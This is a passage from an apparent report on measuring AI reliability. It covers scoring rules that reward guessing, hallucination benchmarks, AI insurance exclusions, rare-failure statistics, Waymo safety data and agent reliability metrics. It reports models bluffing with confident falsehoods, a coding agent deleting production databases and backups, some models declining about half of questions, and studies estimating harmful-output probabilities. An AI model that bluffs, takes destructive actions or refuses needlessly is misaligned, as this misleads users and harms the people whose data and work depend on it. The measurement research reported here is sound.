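The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes an error made with 99% confidence from one made with 99.99%. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, and a single error at 100% confidence makes the average infinite. This is useful if such an error would be catastrophic, but a nuisance if the test set contains a few wrong labels, because those labels may then account for most of the model's penalty.

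Neither rule makes up for the rarity of unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's expected Brier penalty on them is 0.39, and reporting 60% would lower it to 0.24. But that change would improve its average score over all inputs only from 0.0137 to 0.0122. A developer has to score unfamiliar inputs separately to see the problem.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models ignore confidence, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. In their example, a model that always guesses outscores one that has the same knowledge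 but admits when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give it partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing a falsehood. Such scoring encourages guessing. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a random guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

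Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so the grading rule influences models indirectly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct influence. Some developers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn rewards. A response without the right number earns nothing, so training never rewards the model for declining to answer.

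Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule in the form of points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3.)

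Take a model that reports 95% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. With a target of 90%, it answers them all and expects

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points per answer

If the model's confidence were accurate, it would decline to answer and score zero. Under ordinary grading, the same model would earn 0.6 points per answer, and its developers would have no reason to change it.

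Confidence targets are closely related to the Brier score. If the points for each target t are multiplied by 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t points, and declining forgoes 1 − t points when the answer would have been right. For a model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, the average of these losses over all targets from 0 to 1 is half its Brier score. The Brier score therefore suits people who don't know how serious errors will be, while a stated target suits those who do.

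### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on four of the strongest models at the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The instructions expressed each penalty as an equivalent reward for declining to answer.

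The models declined more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty in the question helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1.

The team also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the grading rule can determine whether a useful safeguard looks like an improvement. The team did not train any models, so the results don't show whether developers who adopt the new grading will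 end up with more reliable ones.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model cannot detect when an answer lacks a factual basis, so rewarding it for declining can't teach it when to decline. The results for the safeguard conflict with this strong form of the objection. Inconsistent answers were often wrong, so a model's own output does contain some information about its errors. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, because the negative scores show that models told about a penalty still misjudged when to answer.

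Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence target to their questions. A model might learn to be careful when the instructions mention a penalty but keep guessing otherwise. They add that some errors are more serious than others. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry, but a single penalty applies equally to both.

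### Benchmarks that subtract points

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the best-known test of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models must answer from memory. With c right answers, i wrong ones, p partly right ones and a refusals, the score is

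100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered just 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, and scored roughly −10.

Scores have risen since then. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 on the original questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Because the questions differ, these scores can't be directly compared with the earlier ones.

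The ranking of these models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% right, and its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it does not get right, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two would tie if a wrong answer lost about half a point, and Claude Fable 5.1 would lead with any smaller penalty. With a penalty of 9 points, they would score about −130 and +18 per 100 questions, though either model might decline more often if the instructions stated such a penalty.

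Jackson and colleagues worry that a penalty of 1 is too harsh, because a model that refused every question would score zero and would have come fourth out of 36. They suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point. By the formula above, that would make it worth answering at any confidence over 33%, which seems far too low for a medical or legal question. Kalai and colleagues have the opposite concern, that the 50% threshold implied by a penalty of 1 does not suit every use. The high rank of a model that refuses everything also makes sense for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. For that person, getting no answer was better than getting an answer from most models in 2025, at least on questions this hard.

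A clearer fault is that the test does not state its penalty. The instructions say only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which gives a model no basis for answering at 51% confidence and declining at 49%.

Refusals have drawbacks too, but *AA-Omniscience* does not penalize them. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave acceptable answers equally often, but Llama declined more and gave false answers to 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. Other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of all questions, which limits their usefulness. The paper recommends that models that decline at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

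*KARL* (2026) uses a score that weights wrong answers more heavily as a model answers more questions, and right answers more heavily as it declines more. This prevents a model from doing well by refusing everything. However, the penalty for an error then depends on how often the model answers, which has little to do with the harm the error causes.

Kalai and colleagues argued that separate tests of hallucination would change little while the main rankings still rewarded guessing. Those rankings have begun to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, *AA-Omniscience* is now one of the nine tests in the company's general index of model ability. The company's version of a legal benchmark also gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule removes the reward for bluffing, but a model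 that declines to answer still scores no better than one that tries and fails.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance is supposed to turn the cost of an error into a known yearly sum. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so a claim over a chatbot's false statement might be covered like a claim over an employee's. National Law Review's *Client Alert* reports that this "silent" cover is starting to disappear. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower form, CG 40 48, leaves cover for physical harm in place.

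Some insurers have sought wider exclusions of their own. According to *The coverage gap*, an aicentral newsletter article that draws on Financial Times reporting, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet, so the filings are better evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI claims than that they have already stopped covering them.

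Trade reports from later in 2026 suggest that many have since used it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, although her company sells insurers the evidence they would need to price AI risks. Other policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) relays a warning that this could lead to disputed claims.

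Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now add clauses that explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for such a claim, and the clauses are usually written for attacks by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS used a valid access token to delete the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Nobody had broken in, so a cyber policy might not have paid. Errors like this one, where the system itself is at fault, matter most here.

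A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*, which relays an Agence France-Presse report, describes how one insurer, Armilla, tests a model before insuring it and may refuse uses such as medical diagnosis. This resembles the safety engineers' approach. Munich Re also offers cover and accepts that no one can eliminate errors entirely.

### Why shared failures are hard to price

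An insurance premium has to cover the expected loss and the cost of keeping enough money in reserve for bad years. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be close to that, and even the worst 1% of years will average only about $127 million.

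Now suppose all the clients use the same underlying model, and once in a hundred years it fails for all of them at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the worst 1% of years now cost $10 billion. An insurer that charged the same premium and kept the same reserves would be bankrupt after the first failure. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at the same time. Some policies exclude such events, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

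Past claims are little help in estimating how often this could happen. If a shared failure comes once in 20 years on average, the chance of five years without one is 77%. If it comes once in 200 years, the chance is 98%. Five years without a failure therefore barely help to distinguish the two rates, although the expected yearly loss is $500 million at the first and $50 million at the second. Developers also replace their models every few months, so even a long record would mostly cover systems that clients no longer use.

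The known claims are few and often unresolved. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false statement in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The amount demanded is not yet a loss, and one lawsuit is little evidence of how often such errors will occur. An insurer can better estimate ordinary errors by testing each client's model. To estimate the risk of a shared failure, it also has to know how many clients depend on the same model, including through another company's software.

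## How much testing it takes to bound a rare failure

An insurer can learn little about a rare failure from a few past claims, but a developer can also run tests. The easiest result to interpret is a long series of tests without a failure. It rules out only failure rates so high that at least one failure would almost certainly have appeared, so it can't prove that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

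Suppose a system fails with probability r on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. A system that really failed 0.03% of the time would pass 10,000 tests in a row only about once in 20 attempts. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A developer who repairs the fault has to start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

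The test inputs must also resemble the inputs in use. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 test inputs were unfamiliar. The bound for those is 3/100, or 3%, a hundred times the overall bound. If unfamiliar inputs then grew from 1% to 10% of the total, the overall failure rate could be as high as 10% of 3%, or 0.3%.

A general rule covers this kind of case. If W is the largest value of the density ratio between use and tests, then under covariate shift

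new failure rate ≤ W × old failure rate

In the example, W is 10, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the new setting contains a kind of input that never came up in the tests, W is infinite, and even a perfect test record provides no bound.

Independence between tests matters just as much. Ten thousand video frames from a hundred drives are closer to a hundred tests than to ten thousand, because a car that misreads a scene in one frame will probably misread it in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this with a second unknown, Λ, the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed. Failures then come in runs that average 1/(1 − Λ) tests, so a clean record shows only that no run began. If failures are rare and Λ is 0.9, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is roughly 0.3%, ten times the rule-of-three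 bound.

### Limits for very high reliability

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to software that lives depend on. Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer and 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure such reliability by testing. Running several separately written programs side by side does not avoid the problem, because showing that they almost never fail together takes a similar amount of testing.

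Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a different calculation. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value of r as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure. The updated probability density of r is t·e^(−rt), so the chance of another t hours without a failure is

∫ t·e^(−rt) · e^(−rt) dr = 1/2

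A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year, unless the engineer has other evidence about it.

The best-known figure for driverless cars comes from a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its makers would need

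3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single fatality along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

These calculations leave out everything engineers know about a system before they test it. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, agree that road testing alone takes an infeasible number of miles, and add prior knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in that much detail. The conservative version needs only one or two statements that an engineer can defend, and uses the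 least favourable prior that fits them.

Take a simple case. Before the road tests, an engineer is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. She wants to show that it is below a weaker target, T. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above T, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a failure, her confidence that the target is met is at least

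θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Tn))

Let T be the human fatality rate above and ε a tenth of it. Reaching 95% confidence then takes the following distances:

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With strong prior evidence, the requirement drops from the classical 275 million miles to a distance that a large fleet can drive. With 50% prior confidence, it is slightly higher than the classical figure, because the method assumes the worst about everything the engineer did not specify. The last row requires no driving because she was already 95% confident. The method only combines prior evidence with driving experience, so the engineer has to get the prior evidence elsewhere.

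*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds substantial advantages if a car's design gives engineers strong reason to expect it to be safe before road testing. A simple backup system whose code they have checked can give them such a reason, but a neural network whose steps they cannot follow hardly can. The paper also reports that naive attempts at caution can produce over-optimistic results, and that the trend in how often human drivers take over is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

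The method also does not make old evidence valid for a new system or place. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), miles driven count towards a reliability claim only if the cars ran the same version of the software. An engineer who was 90% confident about a car in Phoenix also needs a new argument before applying that figure to a city with snow.

### Driverless taxis

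Driverless taxis now provide more experience of this kind than any other AI system on the road. Waymo, an American company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
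|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 7.75/271.3, or about 0.03 per million miles, which is still far below the human rate.

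Waymo's researchers calculate human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash with a taxi usually involves only one taxi. Counting vehicles raises the national human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

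The injury benchmark also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The other two benchmarks are not corrected for underreporting, which if anything makes human drivers look better than they are. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that the taxis are safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day.

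Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough for a police report, and estimated that Waymo's involvement in such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. Their measure includes many minor crashes, so the two results are compatible.

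The evidence is much thinner for individual cities. Three areas had no serious crashes at all, so the rule of three applies:

| Area | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The absence of serious crashes over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta does not rule out a serious-crash rate higher than that of human drivers. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering that distance there without a serious crash. An engineer could reasonably expect Atlanta to resemble the other cities, but would have to defend that expectation as prior evidence.

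The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not meet their test. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, its benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cars ran many versions of the software. Waymo also notes that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in snow.

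### Failures that crash rates left out

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. The school district in Austin documented 23 cases and the one in Atlanta documented nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, so they never entered the crash statistics. Those statistics would have been just as good if the taxis had driven past every stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

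Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company had received at least four more violations by late January.

One of the later cases shows that the option to decline can fail too. On 12 January 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investagated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.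 Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, so human drivers made the same mistake. Still, a safety case that relies on handing over control also has to bound the error rate of whoever takes over.

On 6 November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the regulator's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. A query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

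The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the fleet may have driven much further after the update than before. In an invented example, if there were 20 incidents in 5 million miles before the update and 30 in 15 million miles after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the update even though the rate had halved. The later incidents do show that the problem had not gone away.

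The company's defence has a similar gap. Its safety chief told CBS News that the taxis handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week and do better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Comparing the two requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. That count would also make this failure easy to measure, because a fault that occurs only near school buses should be measured per encounter, not per mile. If the taxis met 3,000 buses with active signals a week, ten weeks without a violation would bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 per encounter.

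Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025. Whatever stops one taxi in a blackout is likely to stop the others, so hundreds of taxis in the same blackout don't count as hundreds of independent tests. The number of past blackouts is therefore a better guide to this risk than the number of miles driven.

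### Choosing tests instead of sampling them

If failures cluster in rare conditions, developers can test those conditions on purpose, which is called stress testing. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a tester who samples at random needs 100,000 inputs to get 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A tester who collects the 1,000 directly gets the same 0.3% bound on the failure rate for unfamiliar inputs with a hundredth as many tests.

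A stress test measures how often a system fails in a given condition. To get an overall failure rate, the tester has to multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use, then add the results. If a shift changes only those shares, the tester can redo the sum with the new ones. Both sums leave out any condition that nobody thought to test.

Importance sampling does this reweighting test by test, using the same density ratios as the importance weighting described earlier. Here, though, the tester chooses the test distribution to make failures more common than they are in use.

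Suppose a car meets dense fog once in 10,000 trips and fails on 20% of those, so it fails on 1 trip in 50,000. A tester runs 1,000 simulated trips, half of them in fog. Each foggy trip has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of the 500 foggy trips fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000. A thousand ordinary trips would most likely have produced no failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. The team first showed how much a single attempt can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next word, an automatic judge rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful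 answer.

To estimate such probabilities, the team sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results to correct for the alteration. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

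The method depends on the altered distribution covering every way the real system fails. If the fog tester's simulator never produces glare from a low sun, and the car also fails in glare, the estimate will be too low and the results won't show the error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models. When the altered model rarely produces some of the real failures, their weights become very large, and the estimate may vary widely or collapse.

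Each estimate also holds only for the request tested. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even a careful estimate could therefore be wrong after a modest change in how people phrase their requests.

### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

A developer may have a thousand test queries and expect millions in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from one to the other. Even if no test query has led to a harmful answer, some came closer than others. The team measures this by each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted output. The forecast then takes three steps:

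1. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest.
2. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in use.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the upper end of many distributions follows such a line. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third (from −6 to −4). The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries would then fail visibly over 100,000.

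Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A developer could use forecasts this accurate as a warning that trouble is likely, but hardly to certify that a failure rate is below some limit.

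The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shifts, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. If a new trick for getting around a model's refusals spreads online, the riskiest queries will no longer lie on the line fitted to the test queries, however good that fit was.

### Estimating from a model's structure

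All these methods need examples of failures, or at least of near misses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether they could use a model's internal numbers to estimate the probability of an output that nobody has seen it produce. They fed small language models with one, two or four layers random strings of tokens from eight precisely defined distributions. They then tried to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To get the right answers for comparison, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but they allowed the methods being tested to use only 65,536.

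One of the methods uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token. It splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token in question. This works if the two parts vary independently, which is only approximately true.

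Importance sampling gave better estimates than this method, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code made from the input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

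*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined how these estimates go wrong on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. To estimate a one-in-a-million event, it might find the 10% of activations closest to producing the token, generate more like them, take the closest 10% of those, and repeat. After six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method was less biased than the older one, although its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method's tendency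 to overestimate became an advantage. The best estimator therefore depends on how serious a missed failure would be, as does the threshold for declining.

Another approach uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and uses the network's weights to calculate how it changes at each layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs followed a simple bell curve. Nobody has yet shown that the calculation works for a large trained model.

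All these estimates are for a stated distribution of inputs, so a shift can invalidate them too. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. By the inequality at the start of this section, if no input is more than a million times as common in use as in the broad distribution, a failure rate of 10⁻¹² there guarantees at most 10⁻⁶ in use. For text, a factor of a million is far too small. One exact text can become common because people copy and share prompts, but drawing tokens evenly from the 48,262 in these models' vocabulary would produce a given 20-token text about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. A useful broad distribution would have to give enough probability to the texts people are likely to write, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

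## How far evaluations of language models and agents can be trusted

Nobody can list everything people will ask of a language model, so developers mostly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. The result is usually the share of tasks the model gets right in one run.

Agents are language models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose each handles 80 of 100 customer requests correctly. One fails on the same 20 requests every time, so its owner can send those to a person. The other has an 80% chance of success on every request, so nobody knows in advance which ones it will get wrong. The success rate also counts a misspelt name the same as a refund to the wrong account, and it doesn't show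 how the agents would have done if customers had worded their requests differently.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure these missing properties. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
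|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Accuracy with faulty tools, reformatted data, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

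The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The researchers also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data it received. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

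Outcome consistency for one task is

C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose an airline agent receives the same refund request five times and handles it correctly four times. Then p is 0.8 and C is 0.36. With three successes C falls to 0.04, and with five successes or five failures it is 1. An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The consistency formula in an earlier preprint gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, explains the correction, and the 15 agents now score between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent can also score high by failing regularly. The least accurate agent succeeds on only 17% of tasks, but its consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten others. Running each task only five times also makes agents look somewhat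 more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because some tasks would produce four or five identical results by chance.

Faulty tools and reformatted data had little effect on most agents. Rewording the instructions harmed performance more, especially on the GAIA benchmark, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

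Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Knowing the average but not the failures

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, but their confidence scores did not reliably become better at separating successes from failures. For example, an agent that is right on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same on the tasks it fails as on those it gets right.

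On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, but the improvement started from a very low level. For most models, dropping the answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. On GAIA, this ability did not noticeably improve, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In Princeton's combined results, the most accurate agent succeeds on 80% of tasks but has an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

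This is a problem for engineers who want an agent to hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong. However, the result applies only to stated confidence, which the team chose because most users of commercial models can't get any other signal from inside the model. Agreement between repeated answers did better than stated confidence in some of the tests described earlier, and it might also work better for agents.

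Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The shifts they tested, such as reworded requests and reordered tables, were much milder than those that made the COVID-19 detectors fail.

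### Whether reliability follows from capability

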